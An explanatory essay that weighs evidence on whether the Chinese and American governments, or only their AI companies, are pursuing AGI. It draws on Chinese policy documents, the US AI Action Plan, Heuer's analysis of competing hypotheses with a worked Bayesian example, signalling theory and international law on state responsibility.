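# Is a government pursuing AGI, or are its companies? The evidence from China and the United States

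## The claim and why it is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Several companies in the United States and China say they are trying to build it, and since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, American executives and officials have often described the two countries as racing to get there first. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, or OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, says its goal is AGI, that is evidence about the company. Specialists who read the same plans and budgets disagree about whether it is also evidence about the government in Beijing or Washington.

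Part of the disagreement is over what "AGI" means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reserves the term for a hypothetical AI that exceeds human cognitive skill in all domains, which is a stricter standard than "most tasks". The usual Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much looser standard. A ministry that funds versatile chatbots is pursuing AGI under the loosest of these definitions but not under the strictest.

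A frontier lab is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Compute is the computing power that labs use to train and run models, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. It is expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026). Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, while most of the top American ones are not. Diffusion is the spread of AI use through industry, services and government, and it doesn't require AGI. For example, doctors in China already use DeepSeek's models to help with treatment plans (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025).

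### Who makes AI policy

In China the Communist Party holds the real political power, including over bodies that formally belong to the state. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the best short guide, though Sheehan warns that outsiders have only a limited view of the internal politics. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership under Xi Jinping, sets the direction, partly through Party commissions on subjects such as science and cyberspace. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans, including the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025, which promotes AI across the economy.

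Ministries and agencies write almost all the binding rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI models and requires developers to test and register them. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, began coordinating AI policy after ChatGPT appeared. The leadership never announced this role, and Sheehan cannot say how well the coordination works. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership and funds large research projects, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses.

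Influence over AI policy shifts among the central agencies. According to Singer and Sheehan, the science ministry led after 2017, the Cyberspace Administration dominated during the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, and the planners gained influence after ChatGPT showed how far Chinese developers lagged. Local governments also turn signals from Beijing into their own targets and funding. Months before the State Council issued the detailed AI+ plan, Liaoning Province responded to the slogan by setting a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. A provincial AGI programme may therefore reflect the wishes of the Politburo, the province's desire for investment, or both.

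American authority is scattered too. The White House sets policy through executive orders and plans, above all the AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose 103 recommendations fall to many agencies. The people who shape that policy change often. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the two Silicon Valley figures who had shaped the administration's AI agenda, had stepped back or were about to leave. It also reported that influence was passing to a wider group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

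The Department of Commerce controls exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models. The Department of Energy offers federal land for data centres (Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). With its 17 national laboratories, it also leads the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI (Scientific American). The Department of Defense is a large customer, and its AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, 2026). Congress controls spending and legislation, and it does not always follow the White House or the industry. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it never became law.

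### Is Beijing racing?

The strongest published case that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI is Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025). Johnson traces this goal from the 2017 plan, which listed AI with strong powers of generalisation among its research aims, through a 2018 Politburo session at which Xi urged scientists into AI's uncharted zones. He then follows it through the AGI institute that opened in Beijing in 2020 with city and ministry backing, to the AI+ plan. He argues that frontier research and diffusion are two parts of one strategy, in which deployment brings growth and political legitimacy while breakthroughs bring control over core technology. On this account, official enthusiasm for diffusion is not evidence against an AGI goal.

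That last step is good, and it refutes some lazy arguments on the other side. But Johnson often has to supply the word "AGI" where Chinese leaders did not use it. Johnson concedes that Xi's 2018 speech left the term out. Transformer points out that the AI+ plan does not mention AGI either; Johnson links the plan to AGI by counting AI agents and large general models as "applied AGI".

CSET defends a more modest version of the claim, that China has never played down its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI and backs several routes at once: large language models, brain-inspired systems, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. A government can pursue AGI this way without hurrying, so the finding is stronger evidence of a Chinese AGI effort than of a race. Backing several routes also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If embodied AI is a route to AGI, as a number of leading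 Chinese scientists believe, then money for factory robots may serve AGI, manufacturing, or both.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published a dialogue between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about whether Chinese leaders are "AGI-pilled". In the dialogue, the term means believing that AI will probably surpass people in essentially every relevant cognitive domain within years rather than decades, and that this justifies investment on a huge scale.

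The Believer first cites older commitments, including the State Council's 2017 goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Skeptic replies that Beijing then had narrow uses in mind, such as facial recognition and industrial automation. The Believer next cites the Politburo's call in spring 2023 for the development of AGI. The Skeptic answers that the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained the phrase a couple of months later as AI that can handle many tasks rather than one. The industry ministry then included AGI in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

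The Believer next cites DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both the premier and Xi within weeks of the company's breakthrough in January 2025. The Skeptic notes that hardware manufacturers got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's annual work report later promised wider application of large models but did not mention AGI. The Believer also points to the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. The Skeptic replies that this is $28 billion a year for everything from chips to biomanufacturing, while the backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year.

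Their disagreement about chips is harder to settle. The Believer thinks Chinese firms would build giant clusters if American export controls let them buy the hardware. The Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them across small and often underused sites. The Skeptic concludes that China lacks conviction rather than hardware. That may be right, but the chips would be just as scattered if dozens of provinces and companies each built their own data centre, whatever the Politburo believed about AGI.

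ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, most clearly on government policy, where it found no sign that senior officials expected AGI soon and no central push to pool resources. It also criticised its own question for treating China as a single actor, when startup founders dream of AGI and officials want practical results. That criticism applies to much of the dialogue too, because the Believer cites Liang's ambitions and Alibaba's spending plans, and the Skeptic cites low valuations and nervous investors, all of which are facts about companies. The newsletter said it would change its assessment if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and changed their tone in public.

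Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute takes a similar view in *China's AI Strategy* (2025). He reads the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI as a push for adoption, based on the official headline's call for self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach". Self-reliance, which means not depending on foreign suppliers for key technology, can even slow AI development. According to Chan's Brookings essay, after Washington relaxed its controls on one advanced Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports of it to favour Chinese chipmakers.

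### A race between American companies

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify the race.

Their evidence about Beijing covers both beliefs and conduct. Most influential Chinese policy advisers, they write, see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one. The top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target, and it is unclear whether they want it. The state has put its effort into AI adoption and into supplying compute and data to firms large and small, with no sign of a crash programme. The evidence about beliefs is weaker, because a government can work towards something it does not expect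 soon. The lack of a crash programme is more direct evidence against a race, provided outsiders would notice such a programme.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a more mixed picture in Washington than their headline suggests. Under President Biden, they note, the wish to keep an AGI lead over China reportedly helped motivate chip export controls. The Trump administration has seemed more sceptical of AGI and more interested in the global dominance of American technology. Transformer quotes Krishnan, then a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An American company's AGI plans may therefore be as poor a guide to its government's aims as a Chinese company's plans are to Beijing's.

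Sceptical readings of China have been challenged more in 2026. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, finds that the old certainty has weakened since a leaked transcript from May showed Liang still set on AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most observers think. Another article in The Wire China calls the "not AGI-pilled" view a misconception, citing the strength of two new Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Nearly all of this evidence concerns laboratories. The evidence from the government is a line in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* translates as an instruction to "explore pathways toward" AGI. The wording is cautious, but it gives the Believer more support than earlier national plans did.

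### What people use the claim for

American companies have cited Chinese competition to argue against regulation since at least 2018, according to Transformer. That year Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times while arguing for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

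The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author is writing with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources. And a claim can be convenient for the people who make it and still be true. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Abiri avoids this difficulty by accepting that the rivalry exists but disputing that it justifies giving up safety rules for speed. Abiri argues that a lead gained this way will not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months.

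People have used the same claim to argue for opposite policies on export controls. Some Biden officials thought that AGI was close and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance, so they wanted to withhold chips. David Sacks also saw a race, but he said victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. Beijing called this a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

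The claim most affects whether agreements look possible. In conversations about AI safety, Thompson often hears that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't, so America can't. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the political version of this argument in September 2026, when he said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters.

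"China won't" is a statement about a government's intentions, and the evidence for it is mixed. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that Chinese officials pushed back against the idea, while people in technology and policy circles were sceptical but did not reject it outright. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither agreed to slow anything down, as *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes, and President Trump said that both wanted to leave AI where it was. If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely adopted, limits on the most powerful models might not hinder it much. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage, but told Thompson that the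 prisoner's dilemma is real: each side has reason to fear that the other will exploit its restraint.

Talk of a race can add to that fear. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

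## How to tell a government's goal from its companies' behaviour

A government can be involved in a company's AI research at five levels. It permits research that it could stop. It encourages the research when officials praise it, invite the founders to meetings or relax rules that hinder it. It funds the research by giving grants, making cheap loans or buying shares. It commissions the research when it specifies a result and pays for delivery. It directs the research when officials decide what the lab builds and how it uses its staff and chips. The order is rough, since a regulator can give a company orders without paying it anything.

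A policy goal is an outcome that a government has adopted as its own and directs resources towards. A government that merely permits or encourages a lab to seek AGI does not have AGI as a policy goal. Funding is harder to classify. A state fund might buy shares in a frontier lab for the profit, to keep foreign investors out, or to win a customer for domestic chips. In each case the government would be funding people who want AGI without sharing their goal. Funding is good evidence of an AGI goal if its terms depend on progress towards general capability, as with a grant that ends unless the lab's models master a wide range of new tasks.

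AGI is a government's policy goal when the government commissions it, directs a lab to build it, or funds a lab on terms that make AGI the purpose of the money. A defence ministry that orders a translation system from a frontier lab has commissioned only translation, even if the lab's founder plans to spend the proceeds on AGI. Similarly, a government that makes a lab switch to domestic chips is directing it towards self-reliance, not AGI.

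### Three explanations

Three explanations could account for a government's AI activity. Explanation A is that the state is pursuing AGI itself, and its leaders would give up other things they value to get it. Explanation B is that the state wants broad AI strength, meaning diffusion and self-reliance, and its leaders may welcome AGI, but only as a by-product. Explanation C is that company founders and investors chose the goal, and officials respond with subsidies, slogans or restrictions once they see what the companies are doing.

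A and B overlap. If Johnson is right that Beijing treats frontier research and diffusion as one strategy, the Chinese government fits both. We can distinguish them when their aims compete for the same resources. A chip training a frontier model cannot run a hospital's software at the same time, so a government short of chips has to choose. It belongs under A if it regularly favours the frontier model, and under B if it talks about AGI but sends the chips to hospitals and factories.

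Explanation A also covers both a government that wants AGI within five years and one that is content to wait twenty. The more patient government could protect its chipmakers now in the hope of training AGI on their chips later. From outside, it would look much like a government that only wanted self-reliance.

### Weighing the evidence

The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by Richards Heuer, is the classic guide to choosing between rival explanations of this sort. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer says that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the information supports it. It usually does, because most of the information fits the other answers too. A high temperature, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness. Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" if it changes the relative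 likelihood of the explanations.

Heuer's example is whether Iraq would retaliate after American forces bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He made up the evidence to illustrate the method. A public statement by Saddam Hussein that Iraq would not retaliate has no diagnostic value, because he might say so whatever he was planning. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad would be diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is preparing to retaliate. A minister's praise for a lab that wants AGI resembles Saddam's statement, because ministers praise successful companies under all three explanations.

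Heuer recommends a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst judges how well each item of evidence fits each explanation, then tries to eliminate explanations rather than confirm them. A long list of facts that fit a favourite explanation is worth little, because it is easy to compile one for almost any reasonable view. Dhami et al. (2019) report that intelligence services have adopted the method to help analysts resist confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

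Heuer also suggests a numerical version, in which the analyst estimates how probable each item of evidence would be if each explanation were true. Dividing one of these probabilities by another gives a likelihood ratio. If a piece of evidence is equally probable under A and B, the ratio is 1 and the evidence cannot help to choose between them. Bayes' rule then turns these estimates into new probabilities for the explanations:

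new probability of A = (old probability of A × probability of the evidence if A is true) ÷ (the sum of the same product for A, B and C)

This example uses invented numbers and an imaginary country. An observer starts by giving a probability of 0.2 to A (the state wants AGI), 0.5 to B (it wants broad AI strength) and 0.3 to C (it only reacts to companies). A state fund then buys a stake in a leading lab. The observer puts the chance of such a purchase at 0.8 if A is true, 0.6 if B is true and 0.2 if C is true. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.16, 0.30 and 0.06, which add up to 0.52. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities.

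Next, the state limits imports of the best foreign chips. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably want its labs to have those chips, so the observer gives such limits a probability of only 0.2 under A. Under B it is 0.6, because import limits guarantee customers for domestic chipmakers. Under C it is 0.4, since the chipmakers might have lobbied for the limits.

| Explanation | At the start | Probability of the share purchase | After the purchase | Probability of the import limits | After both |
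|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the state aims at AGI | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| B: the state aims at broad AI strength | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| C: companies lead, the state reacts | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The probability that the state has an AI aim of its own (A or B) has risen from 0.70 to 0.90, but the probability that this aim is AGI has fallen from 0.20 to 0.14. Someone who just counted state interventions in the AI industry would have noticed only the first change.

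The likelihood ratios explain the result. The share purchase favours A over C by four to one, but over B by only four to three. The import limits favour B over A by three to one, which more than cancels that small advantage. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. An observer who began with 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C would end with 0.39, 0.53 and 0.08. The two observers would still disagree about how likely an AGI goal was, but both would have lowered their estimates and would now favour B.

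This arithmetic is valid only if, under each explanation, the share purchase makes the import limits neither more nor less likely. That may not hold. For example, if officials in this country always limit chip imports when they buy into a lab, whatever their motive, the limits would add no information once the purchase had happened. The probabilities would stay at 0.31, 0.58 and 0.12.

Or suppose that a government seeking AGI buys into a lab to move it onto domestic chips. The purchase would then make import limits more likely under A. If their probability under A rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the other probabilities stay the same, the final figures are 0.28, 0.63 and 0.08. In both variants an AGI goal ends up more likely than at the start, which reverses the result of the original example. Before multiplying, an observer therefore has to find out whether two events came from one decision, and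 has to count two reports of a single event only once.

Missing evidence works in the same way. Heuer advises analysts to list what they should expect to see if an explanation were true, and then consider why they do not see it. If a government pursuing AGI would probably have pooled its best chips in a few large sites, scattered chips are evidence that it is not pursuing AGI. This evidence is weaker if outsiders could easily have missed the large sites, and a lack of evidence for concealment does not rule concealment out.

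### Words and costly acts

Since the Cold War, political scientists have studied the related problem of how one government can learn what another intends when both have reasons to mislead. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices, a distinction his Columbia colleague Jack Snyder summarises in *Robert Jervis* (Snyder, 2000). Signals are statements or gestures that honest and dishonest governments can make equally easily. Indices are features of a government's behaviour that are hard to fake, either because faking them would take too many resources or because they are too much a part of what the government is. A speech about AGI is a signal, while the way a government divides scarce chips and electricity between a frontier lab and everyone else is closer to an index.

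*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why statements carry so little information when the speaker gives up nothing to make them. In its model, a challenger decides how much of a disputed good to seize, and a defender then fights or gives way. The challenger does not know how much a war would hurt the defender. Suppose the defender can first announce what it would fight for, without giving anything up. If tough announcements made the challenger seize less, every defender would make one, including those that would never fight. The challenger therefore learns nothing from the announcement and seizes the same amount whatever the defender says.

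Fearon's historical case is from July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning hardly affected German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Germany's secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Governments have similar reasons to misstate their AI ambitions. A government might exaggerate its interest in AGI to attract investors, or play it down to avoid provoking export controls. Observers therefore can't establish its goal by believing only the statements that suit their own view.

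An expensive act can be more informative, but Fearon adds that it must be one that a weaker or less determined state might refuse to take. People who infer an AGI goal from large budgets often overlook this condition. A hundred billion dollars' worth of data centres signals interest in AI, but a government that wanted AI in every factory might build the same data centres, so they hardly help to separate A from B. By contrast, only a government set on AGI is likely to give one lab most of the country's best chips and make manufacturers wait for theirs. This reasoning fits ChinaTalk's statement that radically centralised resources would change its view.

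*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something in advance, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that they will be punished at home for abandoning. A government could tie its hands on AI by publicly promising to reach AGI by a certain date, with a named minister answerable for failure. A vague promise to "explore" AGI would not bind it in this way.

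Sunk costs are the more ambiguous of the two. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, points out that the usual examples, such as mobilisation and arms races, also leave a state better prepared for war. A government may invest in them for that reason rather than to send a signal. The same doubt applies even more to data centres and chip factories because they have so many uses.

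Fearon's theory fits AI plans imperfectly because it describes governments bargaining with each other, while many of the documents in this dispute are written for people at home. When a national plan is written mainly to show provincial officials what their superiors will reward, bluffing a foreign rival is less of a worry than it was in St Petersburg. But a ministry can still distort such a plan by describing an ordinary computing project as AGI research to win a larger budget, and a province can do the same to please the capital.

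### How officials judge rivals

Governments do not necessarily follow this advice when they judge each other. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study what evidence officials used. Its three cases were American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

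Yarhi-Milo tested three theories of how observers judge a rival's intentions. The first predicts that they look at costly behaviour, such as invading a country or joining a binding treaty. The second predicts that they look at changes in military strength. The third, Yarhi-Milo's own, predicts that political leaders trust vivid information, especially their impressions from personal meetings, and information that fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, usually the rival's weapons. The records fitted the third theory best.

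During the Carter years, American officials had a lot of room to choose which evidence of Soviet intentions to emphasize. The Soviet Union signed the SALT II arms control treaty in June 1979 and invaded Afghanistan at the end of that year. Both acts had serious drawbacks for the Soviet Union, but they suggested opposite intentions. Yarhi-Milo argues that officials who already distrust a rival tend to dismiss its reassuring acts as tricks or responses to economic trouble, while taking its hostile acts at face value.

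Debates about AI also draw on personal impressions and counts of capabilities. President Xi's meeting with DeepSeek's founder is vivid and memorable. Counts of advanced chips, like counts of missiles, are precise and easy to compare, but they measure what a country could do. Yarhi-Milo did not examine whether officials reached the right conclusions, so the study cannot show that personal impressions are worse evidence than weapons counts. It still gives a reason to distrust any assessment of Beijing or Washington that rests mainly on one kind of evidence.

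Jervis argued in a 1968 article, *Hypotheses on Misperception*, that the more ambiguous the evidence is, the more a person's existing theory influences how they read it. Evidence about AGI is very ambiguous, partly because the term itself is. A partial remedy is to write down how probable an event would be under each explanation before learning whether it has happened. Someone who judges this only after learning of import limits, for example, can easily find a reason to expect them from a government seeking AGI.

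Yarhi-Milo's classification of rivals places opportunistic states between expansionist states and those content with the status quo. Opportunistic states would like to gain power but will not pursue it when they expect to sacrifice a lot for it. A government could similarly want AGI without making it a policy goal, hoping that its companies succeed but refusing to sacrifice anything for it.

### Would the company have done it anyway?

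Suppose a lab announces a plan to train a much larger model and finds private investors willing to pay for all of it. A state fund then buys three per cent of the shares. Without the fund, another investor would have bought those shares and the lab would have trained the same model. The purchase is therefore weak evidence that the government was trying to bring about AGI. The fund may have wanted influence or profit instead.

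This counterfactual test also applies to the company's own behaviour. If a founder set out to build AGI before any official took notice, and would have carried on under any of the three explanations, the founder's ambition has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is strong evidence about the company but not about the government. A company's behaviour is evidence about the government when it changes in response to the government, for instance when a lab drops a profitable product to work on something an official has demanded.

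Nobody can observe what a company would have done without state support, but several facts help in estimating it. One is whether the company announced its plan before or after the state offered support. Another is whether private investors had already turned the project down. If similar companies without state support pursue AGI just as quickly, the support probably made little difference. The terms of a grant or investment may also show what the company had to change to get it.

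The test measures a government's influence better than its goals. A government might spend heavily on AGI research that companies would have done anyway. Its money would achieve nothing, but AGI would still be its goal. The test can also make countries with rich private investors look less committed than they are. American companies already spend so heavily on AI that Washington could add a large sum without changing much. An American government that wanted AGI might reasonably leave the research to the companies and concentrate on their power supply. In a country where labs struggled to raise money, a government with the same goal would have to fund the research itself, which would make its goal much easier to see.

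### State responsibility in law

*Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the main rules in international law for when a state is responsible for the conduct of people who are not its officials. It was written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under Article 5, when the law empowers a company or other non-state body to exercise governmental authority, its conduct counts as an act of the state while it is using that authority.

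The commission's commentary on Article 5, reproduced by the human rights institute IHRDA, gives the example of a railway company with police powers. Its staff act for the state when they police the trains, but not when they sell tickets or buy rolling stock. The size of the state's shareholding does not decide whether a company is acting for the state, and it is not enough that the law permits the activity. The Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* likewise calls state ownership of an enterprise "insufficient". By the same reasoning, a partly state-owned lab that trains models and sells access to them is doing business, not acting for the state. If the law also gave it the power to license other companies' models, its licensing decisions would be acts of the state.

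Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case on how much control is necessary predates the article. In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua sued. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the contras' acts could not be attributed to the United States just because it had helped to finance, organise, train and equip them, and even choose their targets, even if its participation was "preponderant or decisive". Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed the alleged abuses.

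On the five-degree scale, the court required something close to direction. But it held the United States responsible for its own conduct. It found that arming and training the contras involved the threat or use of force, while merely funding them did not, though it was still unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs.

When lawyers attribute an act to a state, they decide whose act it was, which is a separate question from what the government was trying to achieve. Either can be established without the other. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice found it clearly established that the United States supported the contras in order to coerce Nicaragua's government. Coercion was therefore an American goal, even though the contras' own acts were not attributable to the United States. A government could likewise pursue AGI through companies whose conduct no court would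 attribute to it.

The backer and the group it backed did not need to have the same aims either. The contras plainly intended to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. The court saw no need to decide whether Washington intended the same, because supporting such a group in order to coerce Nicaragua's government was unlawful in either case. But the backer's own aim is what matters when trying to establish whether a government wants AGI, because a state that finances a lab knowing that its founder wants AGI may have a more modest purpose.

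The opposite case was a manual on psychological warfare that the CIA supplied to the contras in 1983. Among other things, it advised them to "neutralize" selected judges and officials. The court rightly treated supplying it as an act of the United States. But according to press reports, a low-level contract employee had written it, and the intelligence committee of Congress blamed negligence, finding that almost nobody else at the agency had paid it much attention. It would have been a mistake to read the manual as a statement of what the American government wanted, and a passage about AGI in a minor ministry document could mislead in the same way.

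At one point the judges did have to work out what governments believed, and they drew inferences from missing evidence, much as Heuer recommends. The United States said it was defending El Salvador against an armed attack by Nicaragua, but it never sent the UN Security Council the report that the UN Charter requires from a state acting in self-defence. El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of an armed attack until August 1984, about three years after the American operations began. The court concluded that the states concerned "did not behave as though there were an armed attack" when it would have mattered most.

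### Which part of the state?

The American government had no single policy on the contras in the winter of 1984–85. Congress restricted its funding to humanitarian aid from October 1984, while President Reagan was still asking for military support the following April.

Jervis also suggested in the 1968 article that people tend to see other governments as more centralised and coordinated than they are. Officials know about the quarrels and accidents behind their own side's decisions but see only the results of a rival's decisions. This mistake is especially easy to make about China, because the Party claims authority over everything, even though provinces have their own aims.

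All three explanations in the worked example concern the national leadership's aims, so the probabilities depend on who bought the shares. Suppose a city's investment fund had bought them instead of a national one. Cities want jobs and tax revenue whatever the leadership thinks about AGI, so the observer might put the probability of the purchase at 0.6 under A, 0.6 under B and 0.5 under C. The probabilities of the three explanations would then barely change, from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.21, 0.53 and 0.26. If the national leadership turned out to have ordered the city to buy, the observer should return to the worked example's figures for a national fund.

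## Chinese policy documents

A Chinese policy document's rank helps show how far it binds officials. The Communist Party's Central Committee issues the most authoritative ones. In October 2025 it adopted Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Xi Jinping called the Recommendations the "programmatic document" (纲领性文件) for those years and told the whole Party to study them, in a speech reprinted in *2026年两委机关理论学习摘编* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Education Commission's reader for its staff.

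The government then expanded the Recommendations into the full Outline of the plan, which it released in March 2026. The Outline's preamble, in EUCLERA's English translation (*Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*), describes the document as a statement of "the strategic intentions of the state", so it is the obvious place to look for a national AGI goal.

State Council opinions and the government work report rank below the plan. The cabinet uses opinions to instruct ministries and provinces on a single subject, and the premier uses the work report each March to tell the legislature what the government intends to do that year. Ministries and local governments write their own measures to carry these out. For example, the preamble to Chongqing's AI plan of July 2026 cites national plans and the city's own five-year outline as its basis.

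Party newspapers and journals, such as *People's Daily* and *Qiushi*, explain policy and publish arguments about it, but their articles don't assign anyone a task. Reports from state think tanks carry even less weight. According to *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026), a think tank under the industry ministry published a report in January 2026 that explicitly discusses AGI. The report is evidence that the ministry's researchers are interested in AGI, not that the ministry has made a decision about it.

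A dated target with a ministry responsible for meeting it is better evidence of a policy goal than a mention of "AGI" in a higher-ranking document, because even high-ranking documents can contain sentences that require nothing in particular. If Beijing sets a province a number and a date, superiors will notice if the governor misses them. But a governor told to "attach importance to" a technology can comply just by holding a conference about it.

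Even the Five-Year Plan is less specific than its name suggests. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, the China analyst Paul Triolo writes that such plans became high-level guidance long ago. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, calls this one "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

### One term, three translations

Much of the dispute about these texts concerns the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". The usual opposite of *tongyong* is *zhuanyong*, "special-purpose". Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a 2023 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, lists three English versions that translators choose between according to context: "artificial general intelligence", "general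 artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The first and last mean quite different things to an English reader, though all three translate the same six Chinese characters.

The choice of term doesn't follow from the translator's opinion on whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. Chan doubts that it is, yet translates a phrase from the 2017 AI plan as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories". Johnson, who takes the opposite view in the Jamestown Foundation article, writes "general artificial intelligence" where Chan writes "AGI".

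Chinese usage varies too. In June 2024 an article in the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2024) stated that AI had already entered the stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, represented by large models. In that sense the technology already existed, so no government could be racing to invent it. Chinese founders who mean something more ambitious can avoid the ambiguity by using the English abbreviation, as Liang Wenfeng did in 2024 when he said that DeepSeek's destination was "AGI".

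A translator therefore has to work out the meaning from the surrounding sentence each time, and the meaning varies across the texts from 2017 to 2026.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, the year after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players. The plan's firmest targets are for the size of China's AI industry. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the core industry should exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when related industries should be worth 10 trillion.

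The plan's research goals are vaguer. By 2025, AI "with autonomous learning ability" should achieve breakthroughs in many areas, and by 2030 China should have made major advances in brain-inspired, autonomous and hybrid intelligence. A researcher could have pursued AGI under these goals, but none of the plan's three stages includes human-level AI, and its basic principles leave the choice of technical approach mainly to companies.

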